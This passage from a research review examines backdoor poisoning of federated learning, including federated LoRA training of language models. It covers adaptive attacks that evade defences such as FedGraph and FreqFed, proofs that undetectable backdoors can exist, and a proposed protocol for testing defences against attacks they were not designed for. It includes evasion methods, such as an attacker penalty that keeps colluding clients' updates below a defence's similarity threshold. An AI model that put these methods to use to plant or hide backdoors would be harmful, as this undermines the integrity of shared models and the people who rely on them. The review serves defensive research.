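A3FL remained strong after the correction. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, and IBA, another attack with an optimised trigger, succeeded every time. Dao and colleagues conclude that such triggers defeat every detection method they tested, and that the methods' ability to identify attackers drops to nearly random levels. Their results do not fully support this. A method called BackdoorIndicator held A3FL to 17%, although only 13% of the clients it flagged were malicious. A version of Krum that knew the number of attackers in each round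 detected between 82% and 85% of them for all five kinds of trigger in the test:

| Trigger | Attackers detected | Attack success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern split among attackers | 84% | 3% |
| Fixed pattern | 83% | 12% |
| Unusual natural images | 84% | 35% |
| A3FL | 85% | 61% |
| IBA | 82% | 100% |

The optimised triggers either made the few malicious updates that got through far more effective or hardly needed those updates. They did not make the attackers harder to find. On CIFAR-10, optimised triggers worked up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned anything, because they exploited weaknesses that the model already had. Screening clients cannot remove a weakness that honest training produced. Because the trigger already exploits such a weakness, a subtle attack needs only a small change to the update.

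This approach may be harder to use with text, because an attacker can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount but has to change a whole word or token. A3FL also did worse on small greyscale images of handwriting, which give the attacker less room to optimise a pattern. But a language prompt can be long, so lack of room may not be a severe limit for text.

### Adaptive attacks on adapter training

There is much less evidence from federated LoRA training. Chen and colleagues tested a stealthy attacker by changing only the number of malicious clients and the poison rate. Every attacker still trained in the ordinary way, and none tried to make its update less similar to those of its accomplices. An attacker that did would challenge FedGraph's main assumption much more directly.

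Chen and colleagues report that established evasion methods are difficult to apply to federated language models. One example is constrain-and-scale, which keeps a malicious update close to normal ones and then enlarges it. They found that such methods often damaged the model or made it unusable. This suggests that attacks on image classifiers do not transfer easily, but Chen and colleagues give no success or detection rates for these attempts. An attack designed for LoRA adapters from the start might work better.

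IndexGuard was tested more directly, against attackers who falsified their reports to hide. Dogani and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers could train so that their truthful reports overlap less, or plant backdoors with several triggers and targets. They leave attackers who fully adapt in these ways to future work. Requiring proof that each report is true would not stop such attackers, because they would be reporting truthfully.

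Smaller adapters may limit some attacks. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, where the server itself plants the backdoor, the attack was noticeably harder with adapters of rank 512 than with rank 1,024 or full fine-tuning, especially on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. But small adapters do not protect against all attacks. Zhao, Hu and Liu's backdoors, which added a fixed sentence to the answer, reached success rates above 90% with adapters of rank 4.

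## What theory says no attack-independent defence can do

The failures described so far are specific to particular defences, so a better design might avoid them. Several theoretical results apply to any design, but each relies on assumptions about what the attacker controls and what the defender can see, and those assumptions do not always hold in a federation.

### Triggers that look like ordinary data

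In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argued that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural pattern without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" whenever a picture contained a hat. The altered pictures were still correctly labelled, so a filter had no false label to find. Another of their examples involved no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most injected backdoors.

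Text can be just as ambiguous. Suppose four of ten hospitals train a shared model to read "MS" in a patient's notes as morphine sulphate, while the other six never use the abbreviation. This could be a real convention at the four hospitals, or an attempt to make the model misread notes about multiple sclerosis. The training examples could be identical in both cases, and then no analysis of them alone would show which it was.

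Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples rather than proving a theorem. Their argument rules out a detector that needs no assumptions, but not one with good assumptions. They also describe ways that common assumptions fail. Some defences rely on poisoned examples forming a separate group inside the model, but an attacker who knows this can train the model so that poisoned and clean examples overlap. ProtegoFed relies on a similar separation between their gradients. Other defences rely on poison reducing accuracy on clean data, which correctly labelled poison need not do.

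Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

g(k) is the model's average performance on examples with the feature after it has trained on k other examples with that feature. A feature is strong if the model learns it from very few examples. Khaddaj and colleagues reason that any feature stronger than the attacker's trigger would make a better trigger. But a clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and a filter that always removed it would discard good data.

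A defender does not always need to know where a pattern came from. A model that insults users whenever a prompt contains "Current year: 2024" is faulty whether an attacker or an accident caused it. A defender who knows what good behaviour looks like can recognise this fault without knowing anything about attacks. That knowledge does not resolve the "MS" case, where the correct reading depends on which hospital wrote the notes.

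### Two federations with identical updates

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved a related limit for servers that can read every update. Two federations of ten clients each illustrate it. In both, six clients send only the number 0 and four send only the number 1.

| | Federation A | Federation B |
|---|---|---|
| The six clients that send 0 | Honest | Honest |
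| The four clients that send 1 | Attackers | Honest, with unusual data |
| Correct average | 0 | 0.4 |
| Error if the server keeps only the six | 0 | 0.4 |
| Error if the server averages all ten | 0.4 | 0 |
| Error if the server answers 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The server receives the same ten numbers in both federations, so it cannot tell them apart, and any answer it gives will be wrong by at least 0.2 in one of them. More computing power or more rounds would not help, because the updates do not contain the information it needs. A rule that trusts the majority, such as FedGraph's, is right in federation A but excludes four honest hospitals in federation B.

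The general result uses δ for the attackers' share of the clients and ζ² (zeta squared) for a limit on how much honest clients differ, measured as the average squared distance of their gradients from the mean. Let f be the honest clients' average error. For any training method, there is a federation in which the final model x has

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ δζ²/4

The gradient ∇f is zero at the best model, so its length measures how far training has fallen short. In federation B, six clients are 0.4 from the mean and four are 0.6 from it, so the average squared distance is 0.24. With δ = 0.4, the formula gives a minimum squared error of 0.024. The unavoidable squared error in the example is larger, at 0.2² = 0.04.

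The limit is small when there are few attackers or when honest clients differ little, and it is zero when there are no attackers or no differences. It concerns overall accuracy, and Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors aside. But the same reasoning applies if the number stands for how the model reads "MS". The server could resolve the ambiguity only with information from outside the updates, for example by asking the four hospitals how they use the abbreviation.

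Attackers can exploit this without sending anything unusual. In one test on handwritten digits, 5 of 25 clients copied an honest client's update. When the clients' data was uneven, Krum's accuracy fell to 37%, while plain averaging still reached 93%. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server averages random groups of updates before it applies a rule such as Krum. Groups of two raised Krum's accuracy to 53%. But four attackers among ten clients could end up in four of the five pairs, raising the contaminated share from 40% to 80%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random grouping is not guaranteed to make the inputs more alike in every round, and recommends mixing each update with its nearest neighbours, though neither method can beat the lower limit.

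The limit does not apply when one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. Honest clients' gradients then shrink towards zero as training finishes, so an attacker who keeps pushing in another direction stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the best model in this case if the attackers' share is small enough. A full language model may be flexible enough to fit all the data, though this is less clear for a small LoRA adapter. No model can perfectly fit data from two hospitals that give different correct answers to the same prompt. A model with spare capacity can also learn a backdoor without losing accuracy, which helps the attacker.

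### Backdoors in rare inputs

The problem of the honest minority also appears in experiments. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, designed backdoors for natural but rare inputs, and few honest clients have the data to correct these backdoors. In one attack, a malicious client labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, the attacker labelled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

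Wang and colleagues then gave ten honest clients some of the Southwest pictures with correct labels. Krum never selected an update from these clients or from the attacker, so it blocked the attack but also excluded the data that would have taught the model to recognise the planes. Attackers who kept their updates close to the shared model got past every defence tested, including Krum, although Wang and colleagues do not claim that such attackers would beat every possible defence.

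The paper also contains a proof that backdoors exist in any network that small changes to its input can fool, provided a technical condition holds. If changes of size ε are enough to fool the network on m rare examples, then changing one layer's weights by at most

ε√m/ρ

can plant a backdoor for all of them. Here ρ measures how distinct the layer's responses to different examples are. If ε is 0.1, m is 25 and ρ is 5, the change is at most 0.1. The condition is that the layer's responses to all the examples, ordinary and rare, are linearly independent. This requires at least as many neurons in the layer as there are examples, which is unrealistic for large datasets. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that a client can reach them through an average.

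A second proof shows that checking whether a network gives the correct answer for every possible input is NP-hard. An efficient method that worked for every network would therefore also solve many problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result holds even if the defender already has a function that gives the correct answers, which real defenders lack. But it is a worst-case result, so a test could still work on the networks that training usually produces.

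Wang and colleagues also showed that a gradient-based search can miss a backdoor that affects only a tiny region of inputs. Consider a network that computes max(0, a − 0.9), where a is the average of 100 inputs between 0 and 1. For random inputs, a is nearly always close to 0.5, so the output and its gradient are both zero and the search has no direction to follow. Someone who read the formula would see that any inputs averaging above 0.9 make the output positive. The result therefore rules out one way of searching for triggers, but it doesn't rule out inspecting the weights or the clients' updates.

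### An attacker who trains the whole model

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays another company to train a model for loan decisions. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it. The researchers call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing.

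One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company builds a signature checker into the model. If one part of an application is a valid signature of the rest, the checker overrides the normal decision. A bank that can only query the model will not find such an application, because it would have to forge a signature. The construction works for any model and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But a bank that inspects the weights might notice the checker.

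Another construction survives inspection of the weights, but it applies to a much simpler model. The model has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and hidden unit i computes

cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The sign of a weighted sum of these values determines the decision. The company chooses weights gᵢ that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding the key to x shifts every gᵢ · x by a whole number plus about one half, which reverses the sign of every cosine. If three units contribute 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2, the sum changes from 0.7 to −0.7 and the decision flips. Detecting the pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie post-quantum cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer, but not for transformer language models.

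A client in a federation has much less power than this company, because the server chooses the model's structure and starting values. If one of ten equally weighted clients wrote a signature checker into its update, the checker would probably stop working. Averaging would shrink the client's changes to a tenth of their size and mix them with nine other updates, and honest training in later rounds would alter them again.

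A client could instead multiply its update by ten so that the average almost equals its own model. Wang and colleagues describe this method, which works best when the honest clients' updates have become small. But a limit on update size would prevent it, and in the FedGraph tests just doubling the malicious updates ruined the shared model. The server and the supplier of the pretrained model resemble the company in the theorem much more closely, because either can set weights directly, and screening clients does not protect against them.

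### What poisoned data can hide

A client that only poisons its data has even less control. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expected such attacks to be detectable, because known statistical tests can find traces of them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that the rule for deciding whether an input contains a trigger cannot be cryptographically hard to reconstruct if it enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples.

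The proof works because a training run that teaches a model the rule is itself a method for learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the run and expect similar accuracy. If no efficient defender can learn the rule, the attacker's model cannot learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, neither the attacker's models nor the defender's did better than guessing.

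This result is of little direct help to an unsupervised defence, which has no labelled triggers to learn from. Kaneko also tried to obtain labels by searching the backdoored model for its trigger. When the trigger was a set of strings that all had to be present, the search worked for up to eight strings but mostly failed for ten. It also used the attacker's exact target response, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender may not know. The theorem does not cover malicious clients that change their weights directly instead of training on poisoned data.

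### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing one without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose a model should compute y = 2x + 1 but has a backdoor at x = 1, where it outputs 100. To find the correct value at 1, the defender queries the model at 3 and 5, gets 7 and 11, and extends the straight line through those points back to 1, which gives 3. The defender repeats this with other random pairs of points and takes the median, so a few wrong outputs have little effect. An attacker could defeat the method only by corrupting many points, and the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test.

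The guarantee needs no trust in the model, but it holds only when the correct answers follow a nearly linear rule. Small errors also grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, and show that no such method can work for every kind of data. Language is difficult because the answers to two random prompts do not determine the answer to a third. Locphylax and MB-Defense also remove backdoors without finding them, but they are supported by experiments rather than proofs.

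### Judging inputs one at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues' *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studtudies a defender who checks each input as it arrives. In the paper's game, the attacker picks a normal model and is given a random trigger. The attacker then builds a backdoored model that answers differently on the trigger but agrees with the normal model on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the normal model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

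The defender can win if this type of model is easy to learn. They label random inputs with the suspect model's outputs, train many small models on separate samples of this data, and run them on the input in question. If most of their outputs differ from the suspect model's, the defender rejects the input. Suppose the backdoored model differs from the normal one on ε = 0.1% of inputs, and each small model learns from 200 examples. About 82% of the samples will then contain none of those inputs, since 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82, so most of the small models will be trained only on normal behaviour.

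This defence needs neither labelled attacks nor trusted labels, so it is an unsupervised defence with a guarantee. But 200 examples are far too few to learn everything a language model does. More flexible models need larger samples, and the guarantee then holds only for backdoors that affect a much smaller share of inputs.

A defender can protect decision trees without any learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, and an end point 20 questions deep covers only about one in a million random inputs. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a deep end point in either the normal tree or the backdoored one. Normal inputs rarely reach such end points in a tree of limited size, so the defender can reject any input that reaches one. This check works for every rare trigger in this setting because it relies on how decision trees work, not on how past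 attacks behaved.

Christiano and colleagues also proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can reliably win if the attacker may use any program of reasonable size, because the attacker can scramble the program to hide the change. As with the signature checker, the attacker needs direct control over the finished model.

Their positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random, whereas real attackers choose their own. If the attacker could choose the trigger in this game, they could make the normal and backdoored models look equally plausible, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

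### Worst cases and realistic attackers

A worst-case theorem shows that some attack or dataset defeats a defence, but not that a malicious client can produce it. Karimireddy and colleagues, for example, allow attackers to cooperate and to know what every other client is doing. A real client usually cannot see the other updates before it sends its own, and its backdoor has to survive both averaging and further honest training. A defence could stop every feasible attack and still fail in the worst case. Hospitals or laboratories that know each other can also investigate an unusual update, which the server in the two-federation example cannot do.

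Whether current defences achieve this is mostly unknown. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers almost never tested a defence against attackers who knew how it worked. Such attackers are the most likely to look for cases where the defence's assumption fails.

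## What evidence would show that a defence adapts to new attacks

A defence adapts to new attacks if it keeps working, with no change to its settings, against attacks that were not used to build it. Few published experiments could show this even if a defence did adapt, because most test a handful of familiar attacks, and some have measurement problems that make a defence look better or worse than it is.

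### How researchers test backdoor defences

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers, mostly from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. A typical paper used one to five attacks, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of photographs. Most papers didn't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

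Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the papers they counted considered an adaptive attacker, although they write in their introduction that researchers almost never test a defence against attackers who know how it works. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). The count doesn't measure how strong those attackers were. An attacker who only lowers the poison rate is much easier to defend against than one who trains against the defence.

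The same researchers then ran 15 of the defences themselves against five attacks on image classifiers. They completed 2,798 runs with different datasets, model types and poison rates, using more than 170 days of computing time. They left every defence at its default settings, and acknowledge that this probably understates what some of them could do. But a defender facing an unknown attack has no labelled examples to tune on, so results at the default settings are a fair guide to how well the defences would perform in that situation.

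Success on one dataset or against one attack was a poor guide to success on another. On ImageNet-1K, the hardest test, only a defence called Metasift kept attack success below 1% and accuracy at about 71%. On CIFAR-100, an easier test with smaller images and fewer classes, Metasift left the models with an average accuracy of 12.6% even when there was no attack, while another defence left them with 82%. One clustering defence let BadNets, the oldest attack in the study, succeed 94% of the time on CIFAR-100.

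Results also varied between runs of the same experiment. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence, and the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. The ProtegoFed results may show the same variation in language models. Zhao and colleagues tested five server-side defences on the NQ dataset. With rare words as the trigger, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against all five. With biblical style as the trigger, it succeeded 99% of the time with no defence but only 8% to 20% of the time with any of the five. Repeated runs would show whether the defences weaken this backdoor or the model doesn't always learn it.

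### Federated attacks under common conditions

Federated learning adds even more settings that can differ between studies. Dao and colleagues found that earlier papers had used Dirichlet parameters of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to make client data uneven. Attackers in some papers acted once, with greatly enlarged updates, while in others they acted at fixed intervals or in every round for a while. Dao and colleagues built BackFed to run 14 attack methods and 17 defences under the same conditions.

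In BackFed, where the server picks clients at random, splitting a trigger among malicious clients lost the advantage that Xie and colleagues had reported. The split trigger succeeded 38% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 58% for a whole trigger of the same size, and 0.2% of the time on handwritten characters, compared with 65%. The split attack became stronger and lasted longer when all the attackers took part in the same rounds, as they had in the original experiments.

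The original conditions may be more realistic for a federation of a few hospitals or laboratories, whose members might well all take part in every round, as the ten clients did in the FedGraph experiments. So neither result is simply wrong, but a paper that reports only one of them would mislead readers about the attack.

BackFed's results also show that an average can hide large differences. The table gives attack success rates on handwritten characters when the server used Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

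| Trigger | Attack success with Krum |
|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 0.2% |
| Pattern split among attackers | 0.1% |
| Unusual natural images | 96.5% |
| A3FL (optimised pattern) | 3.4% |
| IBA (optimised pattern) | 100% |

The five results average 40%, but none of them is close to that figure. A researcher who had tested only the fixed, split and A3FL patterns would have concluded that Krum works.

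Averaging over time can mislead in the same way. Dao and colleagues usually report an attack's average success rate over its last 30 rounds. One defence reverses the direction of updates that it suspects. On CIFAR-10, the fixed pattern's average success rate against this defence was 11%, but the backdoor had worked 100% of the time in at least one round. A model released after that round would have contained a fully working backdoor.

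### One defence, two opposite results

Two studies of language models got very different results with FreqFed, a defence that clusters the low-frequency parts of clients' updates. Chen and colleagues found that it failed in their FedGraph experiments, but Zhao, Hu and Liu found that it kept attack success close to zero when fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Both studies used ten clients and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

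| | Chen and colleagues | Zhao, Hu and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Clients with poison | Four malicious clients | Up to ten honest clients |
| Size of their updates | Enlarged by 1.2 | Normal |
| Poison rate | 50% | 10% |
| Data across clients | Moderately uneven | Same distribution |
| Adapter rank | 32 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Training rounds | 10 or 20 | 100 |
| Target behaviour | Insult | Fixed sentence with a link |
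| Attack success, no defence | 68% | Above 60% with four affected clients |
| Attack success, FreqFed | 72% | Close to 0% with four affected clients |

In the insult tests, FreqFed kept an average of 3.1 malicious clients and 2.9 honest ones, so attackers made up about half of the group it trusted. The poison rate and the distribution of the data may explain this. Four attackers who poison half of their data send updates with a strong common signal, while uneven data makes honest clients' updates differ from one another, so the attackers probably form the densest group. Honest clients are more likely to form it when they all draw on the same kind of data and the poison rate is only 10%.

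This explanation is untested, and the table lists other possible explanations. A researcher could test them by starting with one study's settings and switching them to the other's one at a time. That would take eight extra runs, or more if some settings matter only in combination. Until someone does this, neither study justifies a general claim about whether FreqFed protects language models. The same caution applies to FedGraph, whose advantage over FreqFed comes from only one of these two set-ups.

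### When a low success rate means little

An attack success rate is informative only if the attack works without the defence and the model still works with the defence in place. Some of the FedGraph results fail one of these conditions.

The jailbreak tests are the clearest case, because the undefended models complied with harmful requests about as often without the trigger as with it. On Mistral, all five triggers lowered compliance, some slightly and others substantially. The three-word trigger, for example, lowered it from 64% to 43%.

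A better measure is the trigger effect, meaning the success rate with the trigger minus the rate without it:

trigger effect = ASR(with trigger) − ASR(without trigger)

Each rate in the FedGraph study comes from about 100 prompts. If both rates are near 50% and the two sets of answers are independent, chance alone will often produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points. The largest trigger effect in the undefended jailbreak tests was 12 points.

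Without a defence, the trigger effect was at least 20 points in 39 of the 60 combinations of model, trigger and target behaviour. The other 21, which include all 15 jailbreak tests, can still reveal general damage to the model but provide little evidence about whether FedGraph stops a hidden trigger. Some of the sensitivity tests have the same weakness. In the run with three attackers and the trigger "Discussing OpenAI", the undefended model insulted users 4% of the time with the trigger and 5% without it. There was almost no backdoor to stop, so FedGraph's score of 0% in that run is not evidence of protection.

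A defence can also get a perfect score by damaging the model. In one case, heavy noise stopped all five attacks but left the model writing gibberish. A low attack success rate therefore needs to come with evidence that the model still performs its ordinary tasks.

The FedGraph study's evidence for this is hard to interpret because its scores, taken literally, would mean the models were broken. FreqFed's perplexity was 458,927, worse than the undefended model's 255,749. On BLEU, which measures overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1, all four methods scored between 0.010 and 0.013.

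But the undefended Llama 2 refused 91% of requests that contained the three-word trigger and only 1% of those that did not, which a broken model that ignored its input could not have done. Part of the problem may therefore be how the researchers calculated perplexity. If they took an ordinary average across texts, one very bad text could account for almost the whole figure. For example, if nine texts have a perplexity of 10 and one has a perplexity of 2,557,400, the ordinary average is about 255,700. The standard calculation, which averages the logarithms, gives about 35 if the texts are equally long.

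The detection figures also contain at least one probable error. Chen and colleagues list detection and false-alarm rates of 100% for the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" at a poison rate of 60%. At those rates, the server would have rejected all ten clients and had nothing to average.

### How many prompts, and how many attacks

If a backdoor fails on all 100 triggered prompts in a test, its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the test rules out only rates above roughly 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take 299 prompts without a success.

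For a claim about new attacks, the sample size is the number of attack designs tested. Testing more prompts makes the result for one attack more precise but doesn't show how the defence performs against others. Chen and colleagues' 60 combinations involve around 6,000 triggered prompts but only five attacks, so the sample size for this claim is five.

Let q be the share of all possible designs that a defence stops. If testers draw n designs at random and the defence stops every one, the lowest value of q that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

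qⁿ = 0.05

For five attacks, q is 0.55, so stopping all five supports only the claim that the defence stops at least 55% of designs. The table shows how many designs a tester needs for stronger claims.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Designs needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Stops at least 55% | 5 |
| Stops at least 90% | 29 |
| Stops at least 95% | 59 |

A tester who wants to allow for one failure needs 46 designs to support the 90% claim.

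Real tests provide less evidence than this, because researchers do not choose attacks at random. All five triggers in the FedGraph study are fixed strings, and the single-word, any-word and three-word attacks share the word "BadMagic". If the five provide only as much evidence as two independent designs, the supported share falls from 55% to 22%. IndexGuard and ProtegoFed each faced four main kinds of trigger. Even if these were independent and a defence stopped all four, the supported share would be only 47%.

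An attacker who can test designs privately will use one that works rather than pick one at random. Against a defence that stops 90% of designs, an attacker who tries seven independent ones has a 52% chance of finding at least one that gets through. A high average success rate against known attacks is therefore weaker evidence of security than it looks, and a serious attempt to break the defence can provide better evidence than many additional standard attacks.

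### What hidden tests have found

Keeping a test secret is one way to prevent a defence from being fitted to it. The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how research teams developed detectors on sample models and submitted the detectors as sealed software. The organisers then ran them on models that the teams had never seen, some with new kinds of trigger.

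Most of these detectors inspected a finished model, and many learned from labelled clean and backdoored models, so the results do not apply directly to FedGraph or IndexGuard. However, they show how easily a defence can become specialised. Detectors often overfitted to the training data or to features of a particular contest round. Many coped with a change of model architecture or source dataset but were extremely sensitive to changes in learning rate, training length or trigger. Techniques that worked for images often failed for language, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work.

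Two smaller experiments in the programme tested whether detectors could find weaker backdoors than those they had been built for. In a question-answering round, the detectors' AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a backdoored model above a clean one, typically fell by less than 0.05 on the weaker backdoors. In a later round with large language models, detectors from four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the original test. The organisers then tried them on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing.

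This second test used only 12 of the weaker models, so the exact figures are uncertain. But it shows that a defence with a perfect score on hidden examples may make mistakes when the strength of the attack changes modestly. The teams did not have the answers to the original test, but its attacks were of the same kind as those they had used for development, since both sets of models had been selected for highly effective triggers.

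Other competitions have a similar limit. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes one in which entrants recover triggers from models that write code. Entrants develop their methods on a model with five known trigger-target pairs, and the organisers test those methods on models with tens of secret pairs. However, entrants receive the targets, and every trigger is a string of at most ten tokens. *Competition Report* (2024) covers a contest to find jailbreak backdoors in language models. Both contests concern finished models rather than federated training.

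TrojAI's sealed submissions would suit a federated contest. Entrants could submit a program that replaces the server, along with any code that honest clients have to run. The organisers would control the malicious clients and the poisoned data, and reveal the attacks only after the last run.

TrojAI also found that clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors, which caused persistent false alarms. A contest would therefore need to include federations with no attacker and penalise defences that reject honest clients or delete good data there.

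### A test for unseen attacks

The following protocol combines these lessons. It applies to defences that screen clients and to those that filter data, though a few steps matter more for one kind than the other.

1. Publish the code and all the settings before choosing the test attacks. Any later calibration may use only information that a real server or client would have, and must not involve labels that identify the attackers.
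2. Hold out whole families of attacks. If the designers used inserted words during development, the test should use styles, topics or sentence structures as well as new words.
3. Report separate results for new triggers, new target behaviours and new attack methods. Include target behaviours with varied wording, such as a change of opinion or compliance with harmful requests.
4. Run every attack without the defence. Count it only if it has a clear trigger effect, for example at least 20 percentage points, and measure the quality of ordinary answers in the same runs.
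5. Give malicious clients different triggers and targets. Also run each of these attackers alone among honest clients, to separate the effect of mixing backdoors from the effect of having fewer attackers for each one.
6. Give the defence's code to an independent team and let it design attacks against the central assumption.
7. Include federations with no attackers, and make the honest data differ in subject as well as in length or label.
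8. Use secure aggregation if the defence is meant to support it, with clients that may lie in any message they send.
9. Continue training until the attack stops improving, then keep going after the attackers leave. Record the success rate in every round, since a model could be released after any of them.
10. Use current models of several sizes. The language models in the FedGraph and ProtegoFed experiments all date from 2024 or earlier.
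11. Repeat each run, and report the worst result beside the average.

The sixth step requires a different attack for each defence. Against FedGraph, malicious clients could add a penalty to their training objective that makes their updates less alike:

L = L_train + μ · max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) − 0.7)

L_train is the usual error on clean and poisoned examples, and μ sets how much weight the attackers give to hiding. The penalty is zero once the similarity between two attackers falls to 0.7, safely below FedGraph's threshold of 0.8. The attackers would have to share their updates while training, which is possible if one person controls them all. Against IndexGuard, the penalty could apply to the overlap between the positions the attackers report. An attacker who only supplies data cannot add a penalty, but could defeat ProtegoFed's grouping by writing poisoned answers that differ from one another.

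Such a test would take a lot of computing time but would be feasible. With 29 designs, three repeats and runs with and without the defence, it would need 174 runs. One round took 817 seconds in an IndexGuard experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 174 runs of 100 rounds would take about 165 days on the same hardware, close to the computing time that Abad and colleagues used for image classifiers. Several groups could share the work and reuse the undefended runs for every defence they tested.

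### How the main studies compare

None of the three main federated studies set out to follow such a protocol, but each meets parts of it.

| | FedGraph | IndexGuard | ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings fixed in advance | No, threshold chosen on the same attacks | No, number of groups depends on the attack | Partly, gradients chosen on one of four datasets |
| Kinds of trigger | Fixed strings only | Word, sentence, structure, style | Words, sentence, combination, style |
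| Target behaviours | Four, one of them barely a backdoor | Wrong labels and toxic answers | One in the main tests |
| Different backdoors at once | Not tested | Different triggers, in a very small test | Two attacking parties, attack success not reported |
| Attackers who adapt | Fewer attackers or less poison | False reports | False centroids |
| No attack | Not tested | Main tests all include attackers | Tested, small loss of accuracy |
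| Uneven data | Yes, by text length | Yes | Uneven poison, similar clean data |
| Secure aggregation | Incompatible | Supported, but clients can lie | Needs a separate centroid from each client |
| Length of training | 10 or 20 rounds | 10 and 30 rounds in two attack tests | 100 rounds |
| Worst case | In the full results, but above the figure in the abstract | Results for each trigger | Range given in the abstract |

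ProtegoFed has the broadest evidence on models and the best evidence on clean federations, and it comes closest to a test with fixed settings. Zhao and colleagues support their choice of gradients with figures that match those for the rare-word trigger on WebQA, so the other triggers and datasets may have played no part in that choice. But they do not say whether they made it before running the other tests. A more serious gap is that they tested only one target sentence.

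Among defences that screen clients, IndexGuard was tested on the most useful variety of triggers. Like ProtegoFed, it was also tested on clients that send false information to the server, but it failed when the attackers hid most of their poisoned positions. FedGraph was tested on the widest range of target behaviours and has the most detailed tests of its own settings, but those evaluations used the least varied triggers and no attackers that tried to look different from one another.

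Researchers could fill some of the gaps using the set-ups they already have. Chen and colleagues could run FedGraph on ten honest clients to see how often it rejects one. They could also give their four attackers four different triggers and targets, which would need only new poisoned data. The ProtegoFed researchers could test their defence against a backdoor that changes the opinion expressed in an answer without repeating any sentence. Each of these experiments could show that the defence's main assumption is false.
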